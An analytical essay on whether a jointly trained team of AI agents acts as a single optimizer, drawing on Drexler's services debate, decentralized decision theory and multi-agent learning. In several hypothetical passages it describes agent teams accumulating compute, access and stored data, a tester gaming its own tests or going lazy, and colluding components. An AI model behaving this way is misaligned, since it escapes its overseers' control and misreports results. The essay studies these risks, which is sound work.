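# Whether training or searching over a team of AI agents as a whole makes it a single optimizer

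## What does it mean to call a team of AI agents one optimizer?

An agent team is a group of AI agents whose actions together produce one outcome. In a team that writes software, for example, a planner breaks a customer's request into steps, a coder writes the program, and a tester runs it on trial inputs and reports faults to the coder. The engineers who built the team then run the finished program against acceptance tests that the agents have never seen. The team scores 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Nobody grades the plan, the code or the fault reports separately. The engineers use that single score to improve the team, and after thousands of rounds its programs pass far more often than at the start.

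One could describe the improved team as a single thing that is trying to pass tests. If that description is right, warnings about powerful single agents may apply to the team even if they apply to none of its members. The description can mean at least four different things, and a few basic terms help to tell them apart.

An *agent* is anything that receives observations and picks actions. The coder's observations are the plan and the fault reports, and its actions are lines of code. An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, from what it has observed so far. The three agents' policies, π₁, π₂ and π₃, together form the *joint policy* π, one rule from everything the team observes to everything it does. The *reward* R is the number that arrives at the end of a task, and it is a shared team reward because all three agents receive the same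 R. The *objective* J(π) is what the engineers want to raise. Here it is the average of R over the training tasks, which is the share of programs that pass. *Optimization* is any procedure that changes π to raise J(π).

Engineers optimize a team of agents as a whole in two main ways. In joint training, they adjust the weights (the internal numbers that determine how a model responds) of several agents to raise the shared reward. In workflow search, they usually leave the weights alone and use a program to try different prompts, roles and connections, keeping the arrangement that scores best. The program might add a second tester, for example, or a planner that sees the fault reports. In both cases, an *outer process* shapes the team. That process is an optimizer by anyone's definition, but whether the team it shapes is also one is disputed.

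### Four claims in one phrase

Somebody who calls the team "one optimizer" might be making any of these claims:

- The single-target claim: the outer process pushes one number up. Anyone can check this by reading the training code.
- The optimality claim: the joint policy is the best available, or close to it. In symbols, J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε, where π* is the best joint policy open to the team and ε is small. If the best possible team passes 95 programs in 100, a team that passes 93 is within ε = 0.02.
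- The prediction claim: an observer predicts the team best by assuming that it pursues one goal, and the predictions hold up when conditions change. A system of which this is true is *goal-directed*.
- The mechanism claim: something in the team represents the goal and searches over options for ways to meet it. A trained system that does this is an *inner optimizer*.

The single-target claim is the cheapest of them, and very little follows from it. Training can stop early, or it can get stuck. Suppose the coder has learned to ignore long plans because the planner's early long plans were bad, and the planner has learned to write short ones because the coder ignores anything else. Long, good plans would serve the team better, but neither agent gains by changing alone, so the team may sit at 70 percent for a long time with 95 within reach. (Nor does optimality require a single-target process.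 A clever engineer could write the best joint policy by hand.)

The optimality claim doesn't imply the prediction claim, because J is an average over a limited range of situations. A team could be perfect on every training task because it has, in effect, memorized an enormous table of answers, and then no longer appear to pursue passed tests when given an unfamiliar programming language. If a joint policy were optimal in every situation anyone could put it in, the prediction claim would follow almost immediately, but no one trains on every situation. Optimality tells us even less about a team when the tasks are easy. If the acceptance tests pass any program that runs, a vast number of joint policies are optimal, including many that nobody would describe as pursuing anything. Nor does pursuing a goal imply optimality, since a weak chess player is plainly trying to win but plays far from optimally.

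The mechanism claim supports the prediction claim if the search controls what the team does. It might not, for example if a planner searches but the coder ignores the plan. The prediction claim makes the mechanism claim probable but not certain, since a team with many habits can cope with a fair amount of change without searching.

If the search happens entirely inside the planner, the team is better described as one agent with two assistants, and it is no longer true that no member pursues the goal. A system shaped towards one target may also end up pursuing something else. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses human beings as its example. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and an outside observer of early humans might have concluded that they wanted descendants. Then later humans invented birth control. People had wanted food, warmth, admiring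 friends and so on all along, and these had merely gone along with leaving descendants. The planner, coder and tester could likewise have picked up aims that go along with passing tests in training but not elsewhere.

### From one score to power-seeking

With the claims separated, the argument under examination is short:

1. One metric shapes the whole team.
2. The joint policy therefore approaches one that is optimal for that metric.
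3. Optimal policies tend to seek power.
4. So the team tends to seek power, though each member does a narrow job and seeks none.

*Power*, in the formal sense used here, is the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from a state, across many possible reward functions. An agent with money, computing time and many open options has a lot of power, while a switched-off agent has almost none. Premise 3 rests on theorems about formal decision problems, and the conditions of those theorems matter a lot.

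A team could seek power even if none of its members does. Suppose plans with generous computing budgets passed more often, so the planner habitually asks for one. The coder habitually requests administrator access because installation errors then disappear. The tester keeps its files from earlier tasks because old fault reports help it write new ones faster. Each habit is ordinary and limited to one agent's job. Together, they lead the team to accumulate computing time, access and stored information from one task to the next, even though an observer who examined any single agent would find no sign that it seeks power.

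The argument needs only the single-target claim and the optimality claim, so replying that the team contains no hidden schemer does not refute it. But premise 2 infers near-optimality from a single target, and that inference does not hold in general. Premise 3 may not apply to the coding team either, because it describes a tendency across many possible reward functions and the team has one in particular. For example, if half a minute of computing is enough to pass the tests, more computing adds nothing to R.

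### The dispute over AI services

The argument draws on a disagreement about how advanced AI would be organized. Much early writing on AI risk pictured an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that could do nearly any mental task and would pursue one goal over long periods. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described general capability as coming from a large and growing collection of AI services. Rohin Shah's summary of the report, published under the same title in 2019, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Examples include translating a sentence and developing a new service.

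Drexler argued against the assumption that any system of rational, highly capable agents will act as one big agent. Defenders of that assumption could appeal to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function, a function that assigns each outcome a number. Drexler replied that these conditions are often trivial to meet. An agent that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. In fact, any policy maximizes expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to every history of events the policy can produce and 0 to all others. Saying that a team maximizes some utility function is therefore uninformative without specifying the function and how much of the world it covers.

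His remaining reasons concern how agents combine. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents reach an outcome that all of them like less than another possible one. Clients may want services to compete or to criticize each other's proposals. A client can also consult one agent and then its competitor, which is impossible if they are really a single entity.

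Against the claim that rational parts must make a rational whole, I think these reasons succeed.

These objections are much weaker against a team that engineers have shaped with one shared reward, because every member receives the same reward and there are no separate ones to combine. The shared reward also changes the incentive to criticize. The tester in the coding team still gains by finding real faults, since the team is scored on acceptance tests that the tester can't change. If the engineers scored the team on the tester's own tests instead, the tester would gain most by writing tests that any program passes, which would make its checks worthless.

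Shah based his objection on a lesson he drew from deep learning, that end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts of a system together against the final result, tends to beat hand-structured designs. This had happened in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be following. He expected services to come first and a monolithic AGI to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In the discussion below the summary, he also described one conception of AGI risk in which optimization pressure on a whole system leaves all of it "pointed at" a particular long-term goal. He thought a planning service connected to an executing service did not fit that description, partly because nobody had trained the two end to end, a reason that would not apply to a jointly trained team.

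A commenter there, jvmncs, came closest to the argument above. Services might pass error signals back to one another, as when a translation service and a keyboard corrector both help to improve a shared language model. jvmncs conjectured that a network of services trained in this way is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent. As stated, the conjecture is trivially true, because any network, trained or not, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the network does and 0 to everything else. A more useful conjecture would specify the function and whether the equivalence holds outside the training tasks. Shah, the best-known advocate of the end-to-end point in this dispute, did not think that power-seeking followed from it. He expected integrated, opaque systems to prevail over modular, transparent ones, but he treated whether they would pursue long-term goals as a separate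 question. He found it reasonable to predict that they would stay specialized for bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, though he still worried about inner optimizers.

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the report with Drexler over several months, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a system in which people must specify each module's role and connections will lose to one that learns them, because people do not understand the best cognitive structures well enough to write them down. He also doubted that the whole would stay as bounded as its parts. Somebody has to combine the modules for new tasks, and a trained overseer that does so would need broad knowledge and perhaps very long training episodes. If the overseer were goal-oriented, it could use the modules for its own ends. Ngo also argued that firms under competitive pressure would take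 people out of the loop, until a consolidated system had a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this last case is dangerous. The overseer argument concerns one powerful member, so it supports the mechanism claim but leaves open whether a team without such a member could seek power.

Drexler's better defence against the argument is that strong optimization for a bounded task should strip out planning and resource-gathering that the task does not need. Similarly, a race car cannot carry a load of passengers, because designers who optimize for speed strip out everything else. Drexler requires the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and to penalize resource use and side effects. The coding team only partly meets these conditions. Its task ends when the acceptance tests have run, but its score does not penalize the agents for acquiring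 computing time, access rights or anything else. Drexler's example of what can go wrong is a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns from rewards) with full internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts.

He also granted something close to the argument's conclusion. He accepted that self-preservation, resource acquisition and other aims that serve a wide range of final goals can arise in a diffuse system as "tropisms", drifts produced by many local incentives, and that the global economy already shows them. But he denied that a tropism amounts to a will. If engineers close the coding team's usual route to more computing time, a team that merely drifts towards it will stop, whereas a goal-directed team will look for another route.

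Seven years later, Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many services. Language models have changed the details. *Reframing Superintelligence* neglected foundation models, according to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment from more than four years later. Foundation models are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, and the planner, the coder and the tester may all be copies of one of them under different prompts. Such members have narrow jobs but broad abilities, which makes the last clause of the argument harder to satisfy than it looks.

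In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) restates his case with such models in mind. He argues that developers select parameters and designs for how well they perform tasks, and that the training objective does not include a system's own survival. Goal-directed behaviour occurs, partly because language models learn it from human writing, but he regards it as a pattern that context activates and that developers can modify. He accepts instrumental convergence, the claim that some means serve a wide range of final goals, as correct for systems that actually pursue final goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that practical designs can discourage collusion by giving components adversarial roles as competitors, critics and monitors. That remedy depends on rewarding the critic for criticism, which a single team score does not do directly.

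In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler claims only that some architectures keep highly capable systems bounded and steerable. He lists reinforcement learning in an environment and profit maximization by "AI/corporate entities" among the ways goal-directed behaviour can still arise. A jointly trained team that sought power would therefore not refute him, but his claim also doesn't show that the engineers' own team is bounded or steerable. That team's behaviour depends on what its one score rewards and how far the training has gone.

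## When is a team with one reward mathematically a single decision-maker?

A single agent can sometimes replace a whole team with no loss, and the mathematics of decision problems shows exactly when. This depends mostly on what each member observes, and much less on how many members there are.

### From one agent to a team

The basic model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which describes one agent acting over time in a world it can see completely. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) for each step. The agent acts for T steps and aims to maximize its expected total reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the state therefore needs no memory of earlier steps.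 It always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

No member of the coding team faces an MDP, because none of them can see the acceptance tests. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) covers such cases. After each step the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | a, s′), which depends on the action and the new state. Its policy maps the whole history of observations to an action. The agent can compress that history into a *belief*, a probability for each state, without losing any information relevant to its choice. A POMDP is therefore still a problem for one decision-maker, who does not know the current state for certain.

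Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, extended the POMDP to several agents with separate observations. The result is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. In the notation of *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), slightly adapted, it is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Ωᵢ}, O⟩:

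- I is the set of agents, here the planner, the coder and the tester.
- S is the set of states, as before.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition rule, which now depends on the joint action. Whether a program runs may depend both on what the coder wrote and on which files the tester deleted.
- R(s, a) is the reward for the joint action. It has no index i, and that is all it takes to express a shared team reward.
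- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(o₁, …, oₙ | a, s′) is the probability that the agents receive those particular observations.

Each member's policy πᵢ maps agent i's own history of observations to an action. Restricting each agent to its own history is the only real difference from a POMDP, so the two models are the same when there is only one agent. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) applies the formalism to a team of language models with roles such as planner, coder and tester.

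### When every member sees the same thing

Suppose first that every member sees the full state. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described teams like this as cooperative games in which the agents share one utility function. Now imagine a single agent whose actions are the team's joint actions. It faces an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that assigns one joint action to every state:

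π*(s) = (a₁*(s), …, aₙ*(s)).

We can write this policy as a table with one column per member and give each member its own column. Member i sees s and looks up aᵢ*(s), so the team does exactly what the single agent would have done. The team can't do better, because the single agent could copy anything the team does.

*Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) presents a planning algorithm based on this equivalence, treating the entire team as one large MDP. The MDP's size makes planning difficult, since ten members with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. The algorithm therefore relies on a compact description of the problem.

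Seeing the same state makes it possible for a team with one reward to act as a single agent, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses a small problem of Boutilier's in which two agents, who both see everything, can reach a state where they earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones. There are two best joint actions, (a, a) and (b, b). If each agent works out the answer independently, one may settle on a and the other on b. To coordinate, they need a convention, a common plan or some practice together.

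The same argument applies when the members have only partial observations, provided they all receive the same ones and remember them. They can then hold the same belief about the state, so a POMDP replaces the MDP.

### Two private bits

A game small enough to solve by hand shows what changes when agents observe different things. Agent 1 receives a private random bit x₁ and agent 2 receives a private random bit x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent then outputs a bit. If both agents received a 1, the team wins when their outputs differ; otherwise, it wins when they match. Physicists call this the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

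One agent that sees both bits wins every time. It gives 0 as one output and x₁ AND x₂ as the other.

Now separate the agents. They may agree on any plan beforehand, but they exchange nothing once the bits arrive. A plan without coin flips consists of four numbers: agent 1's outputs f(0) and f(1) after seeing a 0 or a 1, and agent 2's outputs g(0) and g(1). Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, a plan that always won would have to satisfy four equations:

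f(0) ⊕ g(0) = 0  
f(0) ⊕ g(1) = 0  
f(1) ⊕ g(0) = 0  
f(1) ⊕ g(1) = 1

The exclusive-or of the four left-hand sides is 0, because every number appears exactly twice and a bit combined with itself gives 0. The exclusive-or of the right-hand sides is 1. No plan can therefore satisfy all four equations, so every plan loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases. A plan that always outputs 0 loses only when both private bits are 1, so the best possible win rate is 75 percent.

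Coin flips don't help. As Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, explain, a randomized plan is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it can't win more often than the best plan in the mixture. Ambainis (2026), in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*, gives the same limit of 3/4 for players who share their random numbers. (Quantum physics allows an intermediate case, in which players who share entangled particles win about 85 percent of the time without sending anything.)

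If agent 1 can send one bit to agent 2, the team can win every time. Agent 1 sends x₁ and outputs 0, and agent 2 outputs x₁ AND x₂.

Both agents receive the same reward, know the rules, and planned together, so conflicting motives don't explain the missing 25 points. At 75 percent, the silent team is already using its best joint policy, so the optimality claim holds for it with ε = 0, even though a single agent with both bits would never lose. "Optimal" can therefore mean best for the silent team or best for the single agent, and a theorem about optimal policies in an MDP applies to the single agent.

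### Team theory

Economists were studying this kind of problem by the 1950s. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner asked how the members of an organization should decide when they share a goal but have different information. They deliberately left out conflicts of interest. In *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, Radner described a team decision problem as one with two or more decisions, which can depend on different information and together produce one uncertain payoff. The theory was meant for choosing the information as well as the decision rules. In the two-bit game, for example, agent 1's message adds an average of a quarter of a win per round, so the team does better without the message if sending it reduces the payoff by more than that.

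According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, these problems are the static case of decentralized Markov decision problems. Radner found that they are easy to handle when all the uncertain quantities follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions and the cost is quadratic, a case in which some optimal rules are linear in what each member observes. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general static problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method whose computing time stays manageable as the problem grows.

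Team theory also calls a joint policy *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve it by changing its own rule alone. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) points out that such a policy need not be the best one for the team. The planner and coder that got stuck on short plans had a policy that was person-by-person optimal but not the best for the team.

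### The fictitious coordinator

Nayyar and colleagues showed that a team can be treated as a single decision-maker even when its members see different things. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information all members share. The coordinator gives each member a *prescription*, a rule the member applies mechanically to turn its private information into an action. It chooses rules rather than actions because good actions depend on private observations it can't see.

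In the silent version of the two-bit game, the agents share no observations, so the coordinator sees neither bit. It can give each agent one of four prescriptions (output 0, output 1, copy your bit, flip your bit), and the best of the 16 possible pairs wins 75 percent of the time. If agent 1 announces its bit, x₁, the coordinator sees it too. When x₁ is 0, the coordinator prescribes "output 0" to both agents. When x₁ is 1, it prescribes "output 0" to agent 1 and "copy your bit" to agent 2, so the team wins in every case.

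Such a coordinator doesn't have to exist. It uses only information that every member has, so each member can work out what the coordinator would prescribe and follow its own part. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy for the team has a matching strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) recounts how other researchers had already used variations of the idea for particular patterns of sharing, including teams that share the state after a delay and teams that pool information at regular intervals.

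Over many steps, the members have a shared memory, to which each adds some of what it has seen and done, as well as private memories. The coordinator then faces a POMDP:

- Its hidden state is the state of the world together with the members' private memories and current observations.
- Its observations are the new entries in the shared memory.
- Its actions are sets of prescriptions, one for each member.

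Single-agent methods therefore apply. The coordinator forms a belief about the hidden state, every member can compute the same belief, and in some optimal strategy that belief determines all the prescriptions.

Treating the team as a single coordinator who sees only the members' common information can shrink the search. In a one-step example from Nayyar and colleagues, two members both see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each member has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, so a brute-force search has to try 256 pairs. The coordinator can handle the two values of the common bit separately, with 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in all.

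The drawback is the number of prescriptions, which is kᵐ for a member with m possible private situations and k actions. With ten situations and four actions, each member has about a million prescriptions, so two members have about a trillion pairs at every step. For a coder whose private notes run to several pages, no computer could list all the prescriptions.

How much the coordinator resembles an ordinary agent depends on how much the members share. If they share everything, prescriptions reduce to plain actions, and the coordinator is the single agent of the fully shared case. With no sharing, the coordinator learns nothing along the way and in effect fixes the whole plan in advance. Between these extremes, the coordinator observes and reacts more as the members share more. The proof also requires that nothing drops out of the shared memory, a condition that teams of language models may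 well break. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, keep their agents' inputs short with a rolling summary and a limited window of past events.

### How hard it is to find the best joint policy

Turning a team into a single agent on paper doesn't make its best joint policy easy to find. Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a given number of steps, where that number is smaller than the number of states. Their result for teams stands beside older results for single agents:

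| Problem | Who decides | Complexity class | Computing time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent that sees the state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| POMDP | One agent that sees part of it | PSPACE-complete | Exponential for known exact methods |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Certainly more than polynomial, most likely doubly exponential |

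Doubly exponential growth is very fast. For n = 10, the exponential 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

The proof uses a puzzle that asks whether a given set of square tile types can fill an enormous grid, subject to rules about which types may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a game for two agents. A random process draws two positions on the grid and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile type. The team loses a point if the agents name different tile types for the same position, break the rules for neighbouring positions, or put the wrong tile in the starting corner. The agents can avoid every loss if and only if a correct tiling of the grid exists.

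A single agent that saw both positions could choose a compatible pair of tiles each time, but separated agents can't, because neither knows which position the other was asked about. They are like two witnesses questioned in separate rooms, whose answers hold up under every possible pair of questions only if they have a complete and consistent story. The hard part is finding out whether such a story exists.

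This is consistent with the coordinator theorem, which turned the team's problem into a POMDP, an easier kind of problem, because the coordinator's POMDP can be exponentially larger than the original team problem. Bernstein and colleagues wrote that it would have been useful to find that a Dec-POMDP was just a POMDP "in disguise" that could be easily converted and solved with standard methods. Their result is evidence against an easy conversion. With no limit on the number of steps, the team problem is undecidable, because it includes the single-agent problem with partial observations, which is already undecidable.

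This affects premise 2 of the power-seeking argument, the step from one metric to a nearly optimal joint policy. No outer process that finishes in a reasonable time can guarantee the best joint policy for every team. I would give this limited weight, since it is a worst-case result and many real teams may have much easier problems. Finding an optimal policy is also hard for single agents that see only part of the state, yet engineers routinely train such agents successfully. Still, a claim that a particular team is close to optimal needs evidence about that team.

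### One gradient, divided among the members

Joint training usually improves the current joint policy in small steps rather than searching directly for the best one. The case for treating the team as a single unit is very strong at the level of those steps.

Let θᵢ stand for the weights of member i, and θ for all the members' weights together. Each member chooses its action separately, given what it has observed, so the joint policy is a product. The technical term is a *factored* policy:

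π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁; θ₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ; θₙ)

Here hᵢ is member i's own history and h is all the histories together. Policy-gradient training moves θ in the direction that raises the average reward J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The average reward is a sum over all possible episodes, each contributing its probability p times its reward R. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and calculus gives ∇p = p ∇log p. The gradient is therefore itself an average, which engineers can estimate by running the team and watching what happens:

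∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode. The world's transition probabilities don't appear because they don't depend on the weights. In effect, the update makes the actions taken in high-reward episodes more likely.

Now consider only the part of the gradient that concerns member i's weights, written ∇ᵢJ. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the teammates' terms don't contain θᵢ, so their derivatives are zero. That leaves

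∇ᵢJ = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) ].

The terms inside the brackets are member i's own actions, its own observations and the shared reward, all of which are available to it. The update is the same one member i would make if it were learning alone and treated its teammates as part of the world. Peshkin and colleagues, who first presented this result in 2000, prove that separate learners and one central learner make the same changes at every step if they start from the same weights and receive the same data.

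Suppose two agents independently output 1 with probabilities p and q, and the team receives a reward of 1 if both output 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is J = pq, and its derivative with respect to p is q. If agent 1 learns alone, it receives the reward with probability pq, and each time its update is the derivative of log p, which is 1/p. Its average update is therefore pq × 1/p = q, which equals the derivative of J. Agent 1 never observes q, but q affects how often it receives the reward.

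The identity holds only if all the members learn at the same time from the same reward. If engineers give the tester a separate bonus for every fault it reports, the tester follows the gradient of a different objective. If they freeze the tester's weights, the planner and coder still follow the gradient of J, with the tester as a fixed part of their environment. If all three agents are copies of one model with the same weights, their contributions to the gradient add up. The identity does not cover workflow search that changes prompts and connections by trial and error rather than by following a gradient.

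The "one large policy" is also restricted. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a diet in which the best plan is vodka with pickles 10 percent of the time and milk with cereal 90 percent of the time. If one agent picks the drink and another picks the food, and they choose independently at the right rates, 18 percent of the meals will be mismatched. A shared coin flip would fix this, and so would letting the second agent see the drink first. Language-model agents that take turns and read each other's output can often see earlier choices in this way.

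Central control isn't always better in practice, though. Peshkin and colleagues also tested their separate learners in a small soccer game, where two players on a 6-by-5 grid could see only the neighbouring squares and who had the ball. They compared these learners with a central one that received both players' observations and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The central learner behaved erratically and sometimes settled on bad policies, while the separate learners did considerably better. The two setups also used different learning methods, so the result doesn't show that separation itself helps.

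Of the four claims that "one optimizer" might express, the policy-gradient identity proves a strong form of the single-target claim. Training three agents separately on a shared reward produces the same weight changes as training one large policy with three compartments. The boundaries between agents therefore offer no protection during this kind of training. If the large policy would learn to habitually collect computing time, the team would too.

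The identity doesn't establish the optimality claim, because following a gradient guarantees at most a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves. It doesn't establish the prediction or mechanism claims either, because it also holds for any single network whose weights are divided into groups. Each group's update is its part of the whole gradient, even in a network trained to label photographs, and nobody concludes from this that such a network is pursuing a goal.

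## Do agents trained on a shared reward learn the team's objective?

The policy-gradient identity guarantees that joint training moves each member in the right direction only on average, and single updates can vary widely around that average. Suppose the coder has two ways to write a function, one of which adds 1 point to the team's reward, while a teammate's exploration adds or subtracts 1 point at random. The coder needs about 8 trials of each option before the difference in average reward is likely to reach twice its standard error, or about 800 trials of each with 100 such teammates.

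Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, make the same point about gradient training, where one agent's update becomes very noisy while the others explore, especially in a large team. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the relevant property *learnability*, roughly the signal-to-noise ratio of an agent's reward. A reward is highly learnable for the coder if it depends mostly on what the coder does, which is usually not true of a shared team reward.

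### The lazy agent

A member can also learn to do nothing, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Their example is a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots than when it leaves the ball to its teammate. The weaker player therefore learns to avoid shooting and never gets the practice that would make it good.

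The same could happen to the coding team. If an untrained tester reports faults that aren't there, the coder breaks working programs trying to fix them, and the team's reward falls. The tester can raise the reward most quickly by reporting nothing. The team's pass rate then rises, and an engineer who watches only that number may not notice that the tester has learned nothing about finding faults.

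Sunehag and colleagues trained a single central learner that saw both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions. It too settled on inefficient policies in which one agent was active and the other was lazy.

### The climbing game

Noise shrinks with more data, but a second problem remains even when the agents have as much data as they want. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, demonstrated it with a game small enough to work through by hand. Agent A picks a column, agent B picks a row at the same moment, and both receive the number in that cell:

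| | A: left | A: centre | A: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B: middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B: bottom** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is top-left, worth 11. The agents start without knowing the table. Each keeps an estimate Q of what each of its own actions is worth. After taking an action and receiving reward r, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards r: Q ← Q + λ(r − Q), where λ is a small learning rate. The agents choose almost at random at first, then increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

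At the start, then, each agent faces a partner who picks each option about a third of the time. The average rewards are:

- For A: left (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, centre (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.7, right (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7.
- For B: top (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, middle (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.7, bottom (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7.

Agent A comes to prefer right and agent B comes to prefer bottom, so the team earns 5. The actions that can earn 11 seem very bad to the agents, because a partner choosing at random so often makes the payoff −30 instead.

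Once A plays right nearly all the time, B compares 0 for top, 6 for middle and 5 for bottom, so it moves to middle and the team earns 6. B makes this move only when fewer than 8 percent of A's choices are random, because with more exploration the occasional −30 outweighs the one point that middle gains over bottom. With B on middle, A compares −30 for left, 7 for centre and 6 for right, so it moves to centre and the team earns 7.

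The team stays at this joint policy. If A alone changes its action, the team gets −30 or 6, and if B alone changes, it gets −30 or 0. A would prefer left only if B played top more than about three quarters of the time and middle otherwise, but B has no reason to play top while A plays centre. In team theory, this joint policy is called person-by-person optimal because neither agent can increase the reward by changing alone. It earns 64 percent of the maximum reward.

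Claus and Boutilier prove that, under suitable conditions on learning and exploration, such agents almost surely end up at a joint action of this kind, called an equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that they reach the best equilibrium, and here they don't. Claus and Boutilier also tried agents that observe each other's choices and learn a value for every cell of the table. These agents did little better, because each still chose its action according to what it expected its partner to do. Even if both had learned that the corner cell is worth 11, each could reasonably decline to go there first.

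This failure seriously weakens the inference from "trained on one metric" to "optimal". The climbing game has one reward, no private information and only nine joint actions, so the failure can't be explained by the earlier obstacles of missing observations and the difficulty of searching an enormous space. A single agent that picked both row and column could try all nine cells and keep the best. The team misses that cell because each member improves its own choice separately, based on what the others currently do.

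How often this happens depends on how much the team loses when only some of its agents change their actions. Claus and Boutilier's "penalty game" has two best joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty for certain mismatches. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) compares four deep-learning methods on this game and the climbing game, each repeated for 25 rounds. With no penalty, all four earned the maximum of 250. With a penalty of 25, three of them earned 50, the total for choosing the safe action every round. In the climbing game, the same three earned 175, 175 and 150 out of a possible 275. *QSIM* (2026), which also uses the climbing game as a test, reports that many algorithms fail to settle on the best joint action, worth 11.

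The fourth method reached the maximum in every case, so agents don't have to settle for a lower reward. One way to avoid that is to judge each action optimistically, by the best reward it has ever brought. A then values left at 11, centre at 7 and right at 6, so A plays left, and B by the same reasoning plays top. But in the penalty game, both of A's risky actions have a best reward of 10, and so do both of B's, so purely optimistic agents keep mismatching and incurring the penalty. Claus and Boutilier did better by weighting the optimism by how likely the partner was to match.

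### Working out who contributed

Most methods for shared rewards address credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the result. Nearly all of them rely on *centralized training with decentralized execution*. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) defines this as training in which the learning algorithm may use every agent's history and the full state of the world, but each finished policy may use only its own agent's history. An engineer can therefore train the coder with information that the coder won't have when it runs.

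The oldest of these remedies is the *difference reward* of David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. It replaces the shared reward R with a separate reward for each member i:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, cᵢ is a default action for member i, such as doing nothing, and Dᵢ is the difference member i made. The tester gets 1 if the program passes with the tester's fault reports but would have failed without them, and 0 if it would have passed anyway. In the example with 100 noisy teammates, their random contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so the coder's 1-point difference is visible immediately.

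The second term doesn't depend on what member i actually did, so any action that raises Dᵢ also raises R. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a system *factored* when its private rewards have this property. Computing Dᵢ requires choosing a sensible default action and working out what would have happened if member i had taken it, usually by rerunning a simulation for each member. Researchers are still studying how to choose the default. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), for example, concerns one that changes during training.

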